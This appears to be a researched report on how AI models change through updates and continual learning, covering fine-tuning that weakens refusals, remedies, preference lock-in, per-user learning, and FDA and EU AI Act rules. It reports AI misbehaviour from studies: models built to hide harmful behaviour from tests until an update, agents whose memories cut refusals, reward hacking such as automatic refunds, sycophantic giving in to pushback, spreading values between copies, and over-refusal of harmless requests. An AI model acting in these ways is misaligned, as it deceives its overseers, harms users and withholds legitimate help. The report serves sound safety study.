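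They also measured how much a model can hide by training Llama to reveal random strings of tokens only after an update. The maximum number of strings the model could hide rose roughly in line with the number of trainable weights, as the second theorem predicts.

The fragile models are evidence that failures like this can exist, but the researchers say they don't know how often such failures arise when nobody builds them in. The unaltered models in the same experiment are mildly reassuring. After the same step on the Alpaca examples, the ordinary Llama's rate of safe responses fell from 97.5% to 97.3%, and it still revealed no private facts. The losses that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured came after thousands of steps. Milder fragility might well occur naturally, but nobody has established how common it is.

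The proof concerns models that give identical answers, but the altered models in the experiment differed slightly from the originals before the update, so a thorough enough test might have exposed them. Bakman and colleagues reply that whoever builds such a model could add any known test to its training data. That is a good reason to worry about sabotage, but a model that is fragile by accident wouldn't have been trained to hide it.

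### Replaying safety examples

The most direct way to protect refusals is replay, in which developers mix examples from earlier safety training into the new data. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compare two versions, each adding 500 stored examples to the 5,000 for each new task. In one, the model trains on safe answers, which are refusals of harmful requests and helpful replies to harmless ones. In the other, it learns to match the scores that the original model gave to each possible next token in those answers.

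This table shows averages over three task orders. The harmless requests are ones that look dangerous.

| Training | Mistral: harmful requests fulfilled | Mistral: harmless requests refused | Llama: harmful requests fulfilled | Llama: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| New tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| With safe answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
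| With the original model's scores | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| With both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Training on safe answers nearly eliminated compliance with harmful requests, but it made Mistral refuse two thirds of the harmless ones. Matching the original model's scores prevented the decline but otherwise changed little, so Mistral kept most of its original tendency to help with harmful requests. All the versions learned the new tasks about equally well. An operator who checked only task scores and responses to harmful requests would therefore miss the main drawback, the refusals of harmless requests.

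Changing the mix of stored examples gives some control over needless refusals. In two task orders on Mistral, the researchers raised the share of harmless requests among the stored examples from 30% to 50%. Needless refusals fell by 11 to 15 points, while harmful compliance rose by 1 to 6 points.

Matching old scores looks much better in Alssum and colleagues' experiments, probably because they had just given their model thorough safety training, so the behaviour it copied was already safe. With 250 stored examples, Llama-2-7B fulfilled 0.5% of harmful requests after learning maths, compared with 66.0% without them. However, it solved only 22.0% of the maths problems instead of 24.8%. That is a loss of 2.8 points, or about one in nine of the problems it would otherwise have solved, although Alssum and colleagues report a loss of under 2 points for this method.

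*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports that replaying safety examples doesn't reliably preserve safety across models, and attributes much of the fragility to how models represent safety behaviour internally. In Guo and colleagues' tests, the score fell from 91.4 to 64.8 after training on three subjects with 10% safety data mixed in, compared with 43.6 without it. Their score also counts truthfulness and bias, which examples of refusals may do little to protect.

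### Penalising distance from the earlier model

Instead of storing examples, developers can penalise a model for moving away from its earlier self. One long-established method, elastic weight consolidation, minimises

loss on the new task + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − old θᵢ)²

where θᵢ is one weight, Fᵢ estimates how much the safety behaviour depends on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Important weights become expensive to move and unimportant ones remain cheap.

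This penalty gave uneven results in Alssum and colleagues' experiments. The model still fulfilled 44.8% of harmful requests after learning maths with it. After learning to code, the model fulfilled only 8.7%, but it solved 8.5% of the coding problems instead of 20.7%. A softer method, which penalises changes in the network's final internal state, did better on maths, where the model fulfilled 2.7% of harmful requests and solved 20.4% of the problems. But when the researchers made 20% of the new training data harmful, the model fulfilled 55.6% of harmful requests under this method, compared with 3.5% under replay.

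In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tried penalising changes in a model's output probabilities. The penalty barely helped, as their Qwen2.5-7B model fulfilled 33.5% of harmful requests with it and 36.7% without it.

### Restricting the direction of updates

Developers can remove the part of a training step that damages safety. Suppose the gradient for the new task is (3, −2) and the gradient for a set of stored safety examples is (0, 1). Training moves the weights against the gradient, so a step for the new task would raise the second weight, which increases the loss on the safety examples. Removing the second component leaves a gradient of (3, 0). The model still learns the new task through the first weight, and to first order its loss on the safety examples stays the same.

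This simple version worked well for Alssum and colleagues on harmless data, where harmful compliance was 0.9% after training on maths. Guo and colleagues' more elaborate method uses 500 safety examples to find the directions that matter most to safe behaviour. About eight directions in each layer of added weights account for 90% of the effect. During training, the method removes most of each update's movement in those directions, which it recalculates after every new subject because they shift as the model changes. It also penalises changes in the model's answers to safety-related requests. After each subject, it tests refusals and runs a short repair if the refusal rate has fallen by more than 5%.

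After training on medicine, law and code, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 85.2 for safety with this method and 43.6 without it. The method lowered its average score on the three subjects from 62.7 to 61.4. A strict version that removed all movement in the safety directions lowered performance on the new subjects more, by 4.4 points, because some of what the model had to learn lay in those same directions.

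The method slows the decline but doesn't stop it. After five subjects the safety score was 81.6, a loss of about 2 points per subject. If that rate continued, a total of twenty such updates would lower the score to about 52. The researchers also warn that a long enough series of updates could use up the remaining free directions.

### Choosing the training examples

Bach and colleagues filter the new data rather than change the training method. They calculate how strongly each example would change the model's weights. After discarding examples with unusually high or low loss, they keep the 20% of each batch whose effect is closest to the median. The examples with the largest effect tend to require a very short answer where the model would have written a long one, and these do the most damage to safety.

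They trained three models on four tasks in turn and averaged the results over the four stages:

| Model | Harmful requests fulfilled: all examples | Random selection | Their selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 31.1% | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2% | 31.9% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6% | 11.8% | 6.0% |

The comparison with random selection suggests that the choice of examples matters, not just their number. Task scores stayed level for Llama and rose by 1.8 points for Qwen2.5 and 3.9 for Qwen3. The method needs no stored safety examples, but it takes 51% more computation. Llama's rate also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17 points across stages and runs, so it was sometimes much worse than its average.

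It is too early to name a best remedy. O-LoRA, which keeps each task's changes at right angles to earlier ones, cut Llama-3.1's harmful compliance from 27.8% to 10.0% in one of Bach and colleagues' tests. In Guo and colleagues' tests on Llama-2, it raised the safety score only from 43.6 to 48.7. Results seem to depend about as much on the model, tasks and measure as on the method.

### When the old behaviour is what needs correcting

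All of these remedies count the model's earlier behaviour, or a stored set of answers, as correct. Sometimes an operator updates a model because that behaviour was wrong, or because it was right once and no longer is. The survey by Chen and colleagues sums up training for changing preferences in one objective, which the developer tries to make as small as possible:

loss on current preferences + λ × (distance from earlier aligned behaviour) − γ × (memory of past preferences)

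The first term pulls the model towards what people want now, and the second keeps it close to how it behaved before. An optional third term rewards the model for drawing on a record of past preferences. The numbers λ and γ set how much weight the past gets.

A simplified example shows the difficulty. Suppose a chatbot refuses 90% of questions about the dose of a certain medicine. The medicine has since become available without prescription, and the operator now wants the chatbot to refuse only 20%. The same chatbot refuses 99% of requests for help with weapons, which should stay as it is, but a side effect of the new training data would pull that figure down to 60%. If the penalties are squared distances and there is no memory term, each refusal rate settles at (new + λ × old) / (1 + λ):

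| λ | Medicine questions refused (goal 20%) | Weapons requests refused (goal 99%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 60% |
| 1 | 55% | 80% |
| 9 | 83% | 95% |

The operator needs a low λ for medicine questions and a high λ for weapons questions, so no single value works, and someone has to specify which old behaviour to keep before training starts.

Mistral's results under replay show the same problem in practice, since a penalty for diverging from the original model preserved that model's faults. Filtering out training examples that have a large effect on the weights could also backfire when an update is meant to correct a model, because the examples that matter are those that most sharply contradict its present behaviour, and these are likely to have the largest effect.

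Chen and colleagues distinguish forgetting, where a model loses good behaviour, from conflict, where two norms that both apply can't both be satisfied. They find that most current methods address only forgetting. One proposal they consider promising is to keep safety rules in frozen layers and train helpfulness preferences in small added modules. This would protect the weapons refusals in the example. It would help correct the refusals about the medicine only if the developers had classed them as a matter of helpfulness. If the developers had frozen them as a safety rule, they would have to reopen the protected layers to correct them.

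Testing has the same difficulty. If refusing questions about the medicine still counts as the right answer in the old tests, the corrected model will score as less safe, so the operator has to revise the tests along with the model. A careless revision may also delete the questions that would have revealed the side effect on weapons.

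## One model for everyone, or separate learning for each user

An update that corrects one behaviour and preserves the rest still has to suit everyone who receives it. Pooling data from two hospitals produced a risk score that was wrong at both because their patients differed. A chatbot's users also differ in what they want, and there are far more of them.

### What people prefer and what models offer

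*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers people prefer with the answers 21 language models give. It uses two scales that other researchers derived from the World Values Survey, an international poll. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress individual autonomy.

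The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations or help with writing, and chose among four answers. Two answers leaned towards opposite ends of a scale of values, one was balanced, and the fourth was the default answer from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers averaged each person's choices into a score from 0 to 1 on each scale. In every country the scores centred on "balanced", but many people leaned clearly towards each combination of values.

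The models answered the same prompts in their own words, and GPT-4o classified the answers. In English, all 21 models leaned almost entirely towards secular and self-expression values. 59% of people were more traditional than every model, more concerned with security than every model, or both. The bias was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models shifted towards traditional and security-focused values.

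The 41% figure is rough. About 14 of each person's 20 prompts concerned these two scales, around seven for each. Someone who picked at random among the three written answers could easily score anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, so some of the spread between people is noise. The main analysis also leaves out every choice of the Llama answer, and GPT-4o classified the researchers' own answers correctly only 80–91% of the time. And someone who leans traditional may be happy with a secular answer about travel. But noise in people's choices can't explain why 21 models are in the same corner.

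This sameness matters for recalibration because an operator that trains on users' choices can learn only about differences among the answers it offers. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like an answer that affirms their faith, and others would like a secular one. When the researchers sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time on average, and at least one expressed survival values 30% of the time. A user who wanted a traditional answer would therefore have none to choose in about 85% of these sets, and an operator could retrain on those choices every day without learning what the user wanted.

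A central operator can easily apply the remedy they propose. They told a single model to write four answers at once "that represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose to 53%. They then fine-tuned two Llama models to favour particular values. When trained on ordinary data, even data from 21 different models, the fine-tuned models expressed the chosen value better than the originals in only about half of comparisons, which is no better than chance. When trained on the more varied answers, they did so in 70–90%. GPT-4o labelled the training data and judged the results, so these figures measure how well a model can learn GPT-4o's idea of each value.

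Much of the sameness therefore comes from how developers sample and train, and a single model could serve more people than current ones do. It can also respond to what a user reveals in conversation. But it still needs a default response for grieving users who haven't mentioned religion, and any default will disappoint some of them.

### Whether updates make ideas more alike

The gap between users and models could also close because users come to think like the model. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which a model learns beliefs from its users and repeats them back. The users take the model for an independent source and grow more confident, and the next version learns from that confidence.

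In their mathematical version, one model and many users try to estimate an unknown number. Everyone keeps making their own noisy measurements, but they also learn from each other. Let λ₁ be the weight the model gives to each user's belief and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the model's, where 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. The group is certain to settle on a wrong value if

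number of users × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

and certain to reach the right one otherwise. The product is the factor by which confidence grows or shrinks each time it travels from the users to the model and back. With 100 users, λ₁ = 0.05 and λ₂ = 0.1, the product is 0.5, so the group counts each piece of evidence 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or two times. That makes people overconfident, but later measurements can still correct them. If λ₁ is 0.2, the product is 2 and the sum is 1 + 2 + 4 + …, which grows without limit. The earliest measurements, including their errors, then outweigh everything learned later.

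With millions of users, the threshold looks very easy to cross, but Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows. Fact-checking and sources of knowledge that don't depend on users also work against the loop. The theorem gives the conditions for lock-in but doesn't establish whether real trust is high enough to meet them.

The researchers also ran a simulation with 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model. Each copy held an opinion on a topic from an online debating forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarised the group's opinions. On all four topics, opinions eventually clustered near one extreme. They had told the copies how much to trust the authority, so the simulation illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show that people would behave the same way.

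Their evidence from real people comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with ChatGPT through one site. The researchers extracted the concepts in users' messages, picked out those about morality, politics or religion, and measured how varied they were. If the loop exists, variety should turn downwards when the site switches to a version of ChatGPT trained on newer human data. On their main measure, variety turned downwards at all three switches they could test.

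The rest of the evidence is mixed. Over the whole period, the variety of these concepts fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for other influences, all six measures indicated a loss of variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain what causes the drops. A new version might attract different tasks, and what people type into a chatbot is only loosely connected to what they believe. Staged rollouts already provide most of the setup for a much better test of the hypothesis, in which an AI company would give an update to randomly chosen users first and compare their later messages with everyone else's.

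The feedback loop remains even when a model learns separately from each user. Qiu and colleagues argue that personalising a model only shrinks the echo chamber from everyone to one person. By their formula, a single user gets locked in if λ₁ × λ₂ is above 1, which requires at least one side to trust the other more than itself. At any given level of trust, this condition is stricter than the one for a shared model, but a system that learns from only one person probably gives that person's beliefs far more weight. People with separate systems would at least be wrong in different ways, so they could still correct each other.

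### What separate learning gains

A system can learn separately for each user by keeping a memory, changing its weights, or both. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents which improve themselves from experience are moving from research prototypes into deployed products. CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), shows the appeal. With fixed weights, CodeBot can't learn a team's conventions and repeats a mistake its user has corrected a hundred times.

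The Decoder's *MetaClaw framework trains AI agents while you're in meetings* describes a working system from four American universities. When the agent fails at a task, a second language model writes a short rule, such as "make a backup before deleting files", and adds it to the agent's instructions. MetaClaw also retrains a small set of added weights when it infers from keyboard activity and the user's Google calendar that the user is away. This retraining uses only data collected since the latest rule change, because older data would penalise the model for mistakes the rule has already fixed. Cursor needs fresh data for a similar reason.

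The researchers tested MetaClaw on 934 questions spread over 44 simulated workdays. The written rules alone, just a few lines of text, raised the accuracy of Kimi K2.5 by up to 32% in relative terms (for example, from 50% to 66%). However, the users were simulated, and the rules covered matters such as time formats and file names, where the right answer is fairly clear.

An agent that learns from one person also has little data for checking its own changes. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) proves that a loop which accepts whichever change scores best on a small test can keep getting worse while every accepted change looks like an improvement. Suppose an agent succeeds at 70% of tasks. Each night it tries eight revisions of its instructions, all of which are really 1 point worse, and tests each on 50 new tasks. Luck typically moves a score on 50 tasks by 6 or 7 points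 either way, so the best of the eight will score about 78% on average. The agent adopts that revision, and its real success rate falls to 69%. After a month of this, it would be more than 20 points worse.

With 50,000 tasks per revision, the best revision would appear to score about 69.3%, and the agent would almost always reject it. A central operator can run tests of that size much more easily than one user can. The proof assumes a fresh set of tasks each time. Developers usually reuse their tests, so a version that once scored well by luck may be hard to replace. This slows the decline but can also keep out real improvements.

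### Three ways an agent's goals could change

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of a 2026 series of forum posts, describes three ways that learning after release could change what an agent pursues. Such changes would be harder to tolerate than errors in a time format.

One route is training on experience that nobody has selected. Before release, developers can remove exercises that reward bad behaviour and add ones that reinforce good behaviour. After release, the agent learns from whatever job it has. The post compares this to people who bill by the hour and become less honest about their time, or who work in sales and become better at manipulation. This route has the most evidence. Composer learned from ordinary use to dodge bad rewards, and a simulated therapist learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the few users who rewarded it.

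*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that memory alone can have a similar effect. In one test, a coding agent refused 99.4% of harmful requests before it began to draw on memories of its own work, and 54.4% afterwards. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases, the agent presumably tried and failed. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references, not orders, raised the refusal rate, but not to its original level. The study also found a form of reward hacking, in which agents repeated shortcuts that had coincided with high scores in the past. Some agents, for example, issued refunds automatically.

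The case that reflection could change an agent's values rests mostly on argument. When an agent's values conflict, as honesty and helpfulness can, it may try to resolve the conflict by adopting a simpler principle that covers both. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, calls this value systematization. His main example is people who start from common-sense morality and become utilitarians, who care primarily about maximising welfare. Depending on the principle, such a change might lead someone to care about animals or to justify atrocities. An agent that keeps learning could store its conclusions and act on them from then on.

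There are good reasons to doubt this. An agent can think about how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worth reaching, and training may fix its values firmly enough to survive reflection. The writers reply that planning already involves questioning subgoals, and that developers sometimes ask for more than that. Anthropic, for example, hopes that Claude will reflect on its core values and endorse them. The writers acknowledge that several other researchers disagree, and they cite no deployed system whose values changed this way.

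The last route is the spread of values between instances, the many copies of a model that run at once. If they share a memory, one copy's conclusion can reach all the others. Coding agents that work from the same file of notes already do this in a simple form. The post borrows Alex Mallen's argument that a copy that wants long-term influence has a reason to pass its values on, while copies with most other values do not. The values most likely to spread would therefore be among the most dangerous.

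Researchers have so far seen only an indirect version of this spread. Some chatbot personas persuaded users to share prompts that would bring the persona back in other conversations. Every step required a willing person, so this is weak evidence about how quickly values would spread through a shared memory.

### Safety work no longer comes last

Safety training and testing are the last steps before people use a frozen model. The forum post calls this the last-mover advantage and argues that continual learning removes it, because the agent keeps learning after those steps. *Your Agent May Misevolve* provides direct evidence for this, as do the experiments in which harmless fine-tuning weakened refusals. Bakman and colleagues' theorem shows that no test of a model's answers can rule out such losses in advance.

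The Oxford initiative describes how safety test results could become outdated without anyone attacking the system. Suppose 95 of every 100 users who push back against one of CodeBot's refusals have a legitimate reason, such as testing their own company's security. If CodeBot learns from user satisfaction, it will learn to give in to pushback, including from the other five, while the test report still shows it refusing. The case is hypothetical, but sycophancy in current models makes it plausible.

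Longer tests before release would be of limited help. An agent that has worked somewhere for months has memories that build on each other, and the forum post argues that evaluators would struggle to invent a realistic equivalent. Filtering dangerous material out of a model's original training data would also be less effective, because an agent that learns in use could pick it up later. A malicious user could supply it one piece at a time, which is harder to detect than a whole file of training examples.

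### Testing where behaviour is heading

In response, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing how a system's behaviour changes as it learns. They describe behaviour at any moment with a profile, a list of scores for what the system can do and tends to do. Before release, evaluators would put many copies through long simulated histories with realistic users, hostile users and different kinds of feedback. At intervals they would pause the learning, measure each copy's profile, and resume. This would show which kinds of behaviour the system can develop and how likely each is.

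The same data would then train a monitor for use after release. The monitor would use an agent's current state and upcoming work to forecast the agent's future profile, with an estimate of uncertainty. An operator could then step in before the agent became unsafe, whereas output filters catch only the harmful answer, when it may already be too late.

Long histories matter because safety can decline suddenly. In one test in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, an agent's safety stayed stable and then collapsed at round 60, so an evaluator who stopped at round 50 would have missed the problem.

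Pacchiardi and colleagues identify two obstacles, both known from the mathematics of systems that change over time. One is sensitivity to small differences, which also limits weather forecasts. If the gap between two nearly identical agents doubled with every session, a difference of 0.1 points on a 100-point scale would cover the whole scale after ten sessions. Measuring the starting point ten times as precisely would extend a useful forecast by only three or four sessions.

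The other obstacle is that a system may have several stable end states. Imagine an agent that keeps notes on whether it asked the user before deleting files. Each time the question comes up, it consults three notes at random and does what most of them record. At the end of each week it replaces its notes with a record of that week's work. If x is the share of notes that record asking first, next week's share will be about 3x² − 2x³. Two agents that start only slightly apart end up as opposites:

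| Week | Agent A asks first | Agent B asks first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 45% |
| 1 | 57% | 43% |
| 3 | 66% | 34% |
| 5 | 83% | 17% |
| 7 | 98% | 2% |

If every simulated history began above 50%, evaluators would see only agents that learn to ask, however many histories they ran. After release, a user who is slightly impatient at the start could still get an agent that deletes files without asking. Simulated histories can prove that such an end state exists, but can't rule it out.

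Nobody knows how common either problem is in real systems. Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to start with today's memory features and developers to use the results to design more predictable systems. One of their suggestions is an update rule that shrinks the differences between copies instead of magnifying them. In the simplest version of such a rule, every update halves earlier differences, but it also halves the effect of earlier lessons. After ten updates, a lesson would have about a thousandth of its original effect, and the user would have to teach it again.

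Testing every agent after every change is not a realistic alternative. Detecting a 3-point decline in a coding model takes about 3,750 tasks per version. If a million users each had a separately trained version, one round of checks would take 3.75 billion tasks.

### Three arrangements compared

An operator can make every change centrally, leave all learning to each user's copy, or set central limits within which each copy adjusts:

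| | Central only | Local only | Central limits, local adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit | One default for everyone | Closest to each user, if the feedback is sound | Close, within the limits |
| Testing | One version per update | A different system for each user | One shared version, plus samples of how it changes in use |
| Spread of faults | Reach everyone | Stay with one user unless copies share what they learn | Depends on which part is faulty |
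| Correction | One fix or rollback | Someone has to find and repair each copy | Operator can replace the shared part or clear the local one |

Central updates and separate learning for each user may do the same harm on average. If a central update has a 1% chance of failing for all of a million users, the expected number affected is 10,000, the same as if 1% of a million separate systems fail. But a central failure is easy to notice and has one cause. OpenAI noticed the flattery within days and reversed the update for everyone. Ten thousand separate failures could each look like an isolated problem, and their causes might all differ. Copies that share a memory without central checks have both drawbacks, because experience that nobody has selected can change all of them.

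Central correction is therefore a safeguard, and local-only learning weakens it. A safety update trained on one set of weights may work differently on a million others. Llama-3-8B's compliance with harmful requests after three harmless updates depended heavily on the order of those updates, and users' copies would differ by much more than update order. According to the forum post, learning after release also has an advantage, because an operator who finds an agent misbehaving in a new situation could quickly train it to do better. It adds that methods that teach skills well may not teach values equally well.

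The risks of local learning depend largely on where it is stored. According to the forum post, the risks it describes are much less severe if people can inspect what the agent has learned and the agent can't move arbitrarily far from the version that evaluators tested. A text memory meets the first condition, and limiting its size helps with the second. A monitor can also search the memory for worrying conclusions, and the user can edit it. The Oxford initiative notes that an operator can delete a harmful document but has no reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from weights.

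Readable memory reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. The coding agent's refusals fell by almost half even though its weights hadn't changed. Its memories were strategies supplied with each request, so removing them would restore the agent that refused 99.4% of the time. Retraining an agent on the same experience would be harder to undo.

Text may also be too limited for some work. Steven Byrnes, quoted in the forum post, argues that no agent could develop whole new fields of knowledge through notes alone. According to the post, notes may be enough for most office jobs, and companies will probably keep agents with unlimited weight changes mainly for internal use. The post also warns that open-source developers might release such agents anyway, and that competition could then push the companies to follow.

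For most current uses, the third arrangement looks best. A shared, tested model would handle refusals of dangerous requests, and a small readable memory would hold each user's conventions and preferences. Epic's second sepsis model is similar, with a central design and parameters fitted at each hospital. The Oxford initiative also suggests protections such as a log of everything the system learns and an automatic retest when it moves too far from its tested state. For systems whose weights change, it suggests keeping the components that produce safe behaviour separate from those that learn. It admits that none of these protections is fully developed. Separating the components would be especially hard, because training can weaken refusals without changing anything researchers have identified as a refusal mechanism.

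The arrangement also leaves a good deal of power at the centre. Local adjustment works only if the shared model can produce what the user wants. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, showing a model ten examples of preferred answers barely moved it towards the chosen values when the examples came from ordinary samples. People who relied on GPT-4o would point out that an operator able to clear a harmful memory can also clear one that a user spent months building. Somebody also has to decide what belongs in the fixed part. Most people would keep refusals to help with weapons fixed and let users choose a religious answer to grief. Political and moral questions are harder to place, because fixing the answers centrally imposes one view on everyone, while leaving them to each user's copy risks having it agree with whatever that user already believes.

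## Rules for systems that change after approval: the FDA and the EU AI Act

In medicine, an operator can't always decide alone which parts of a system may change. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises many medical devices, including diagnostic software, before they go on sale, and it bases each decision on tests of one version. An update creates a version the FDA hasn't examined.

Approval would mean little if manufacturers could change anything afterwards, but requiring a new approval for every change would leave patients with outdated models. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA generally requires a new submission when a device needs changes after it goes on sale. European device law has a similar rule. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the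 paperwork and cost often lead manufacturers to sell a model that never changes.

### Approving changes in advance

The FDA proposed a way round this in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the changes described in the plan without seeking authorisation again.

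The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It has the same three parts as the FDA's December 2024 edition. The FDA Group's *RA/QA News Roll* (2025) reports that the revision removed references to Biden-era AI policy. The parts are:

- a description of the planned changes, including how often the manufacturer expects to make them and whether they will reach every device or only some sites;
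- a protocol for making and testing each change, with pass marks fixed beforehand, and for releasing it and monitoring the results;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all of them together.

OpenAI could have used the last of these in April 2025, when several changes to GPT-4o had each looked beneficial in separate tests.

The FDA recommends that a plan contain only a few specific changes, all of which the manufacturer can test. The changes must keep the device within its intended use. Three kinds of change may qualify: retraining the model on new data of the same type, adding inputs such as images from another make of scanner, and adapting the device to a subgroup of the patients it already covers.

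A plan can include updates that the software makes by itself, and the FDA suggests setting firm limits on them. It can also include local adaptation, if the manufacturer states which local conditions justify it. A manufacturer that departs from its plan may be selling the device illegally, and changing the plan generally requires a new submission.

### One device, two updates

One of the FDA's hypothetical devices is intensive care software that reads heart, blood pressure and oxygen signals from a bedside monitor and sounds an alarm when a patient is becoming unstable. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as the new version still catches nearly as many real episodes as the original.

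Suppose the original catches 90% of episodes and the plan allows a loss of at most 3 percentage points (the FDA leaves the numbers blank). The retrained model gives far fewer false alarms and catches 890 of 1,000 test episodes, or 89%. The margin of error is 1.9 points, so the true figure is probably at least 87.1%, and the update passes. If the manufacturer had tested only 500 episodes and got the same 89%, the margin would be 2.7 points. The true figure could then be as low as 86.3%, and the update would fail. (Both calculations treat the original 90% as exact.)

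After a pass, the manufacturer releases the update, revises the labelling, tells users and keeps a record. It sends the FDA no new submission.

The FDA recommends testing each new version against both the original and the most recent earlier version. The comparison with the original helps catch a slow decline that could go unnoticed across releases as frequent as Cursor's.

In the FDA's second scenario, the manufacturer retrains the model and finds that it can now recognise instability before it begins. Its false alarm and detection rates are unchanged, but the manufacturer wants to advertise the early warning. This needs a new submission, because the plan has no method for testing whether the model can predict instability. Strictness makes sense here, because a correct warning would look like a false alarm whenever doctors acted on it in time to prevent the instability.

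Even a planned change can need a new submission if the manufacturer doesn't test it as planned. In another of the FDA's examples, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains it as planned but has to use a different standard for the right answer, so the change needs a new submission. Without this rule, a manufacturer could improve its results by choosing a standard that favors its software. The sepsis model at Mass General Brigham, for example, scored better under some definitions of sepsis than under others.

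### How many devices have a plan

Few manufacturers use these plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois et al., 2026) examined 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The researchers call this a missed opportunity and say that the barriers to using the plans remain unidentified. The FDA issued its final guidance only in December 2024, so the figure may rise. Some manufacturers may not want to change their models.

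The researchers also checked what manufacturers disclosed about the plans. They found a list of changes for 90% of the devices, but an explanation of how users would be told about them for only 74%. All four elements they looked for were present for 72%, so buyers of about 12 devices could not find everything the FDA recommends telling them.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under such a plan. Fibresolve is software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. After its developers retrained it, the new version had to meet the original's targets for sensitivity and specificity (the shares of sick and healthy patients it classifies correctly). No patient's data could appear in both training and testing. The developers also compared the two versions' performance in subgroups of patients,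 to make sure the new one did not do worse in any subgroup by more than a set margin.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies a similar idea beyond medicine. Its strictest rules cover high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or education and many AI medical devices. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification".

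Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after sale, Article 43(4) adds that changes the provider determined in advance and documented do not count. Applied to a hypothetical hiring tool, the test works like this:

| Change | Planned in the first assessment? | Affects compliance or purpose? | New assessment? |
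|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly retraining within documented limits | Yes | Possibly | No |
| Clearer layout of the results page | No | No | No |
| New data source that makes rankings less accurate for older applicants | No | Yes | Yes |
| Use for choosing whom to dismiss | No | Yes | Yes |

The Act requires a detailed description of the planned changes but doesn't limit how broad those changes can be. For most high-risk uses outside regulated products, including hiring, the provider also does the assessment itself. A company could therefore write a plan that allows broad changes and approve it itself, whereas an American device manufacturer needs the FDA's approval.

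Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that continue to learn to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs. A clear example is the intensive-care model that predicted a patient's death and so helped deny the treatment that might have prevented it. It is less clear whether the rule covers a score that was accurate at first and then seemed to overpredict because doctors acted on it, since its outputs were not biased until someone recalibrated them.

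The definition of a substantial modification also covers only changes to the system. The four hospital systems that Kopanitsa followed lost calibration although nobody altered them, so they would not have needed a new assessment under this definition. Article 72 of the Act addresses this drift by requiring providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. If providers neglected this duty, the law would make it harder to update a system than to let its performance decline.

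### What applies now

Hardly any of this has practical effect yet, because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules. CMS, a law firm, gives the dates:

| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 |
| Standalone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

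The standalone systems were due to come under the rules in August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this, citing late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. It also revised the requirements for monitoring after sale, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

Under Article 111(2), the high-risk rules will generally apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the new dates. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the July regulation clarified who can benefit from this concession. It spares companies from reassessing every old product at once, but it also gives them a reason not to correct an ageing model. A provider that makes a major correction in 2028 takes on all the high-risk duties, most of which it could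 have avoided by correcting nothing.

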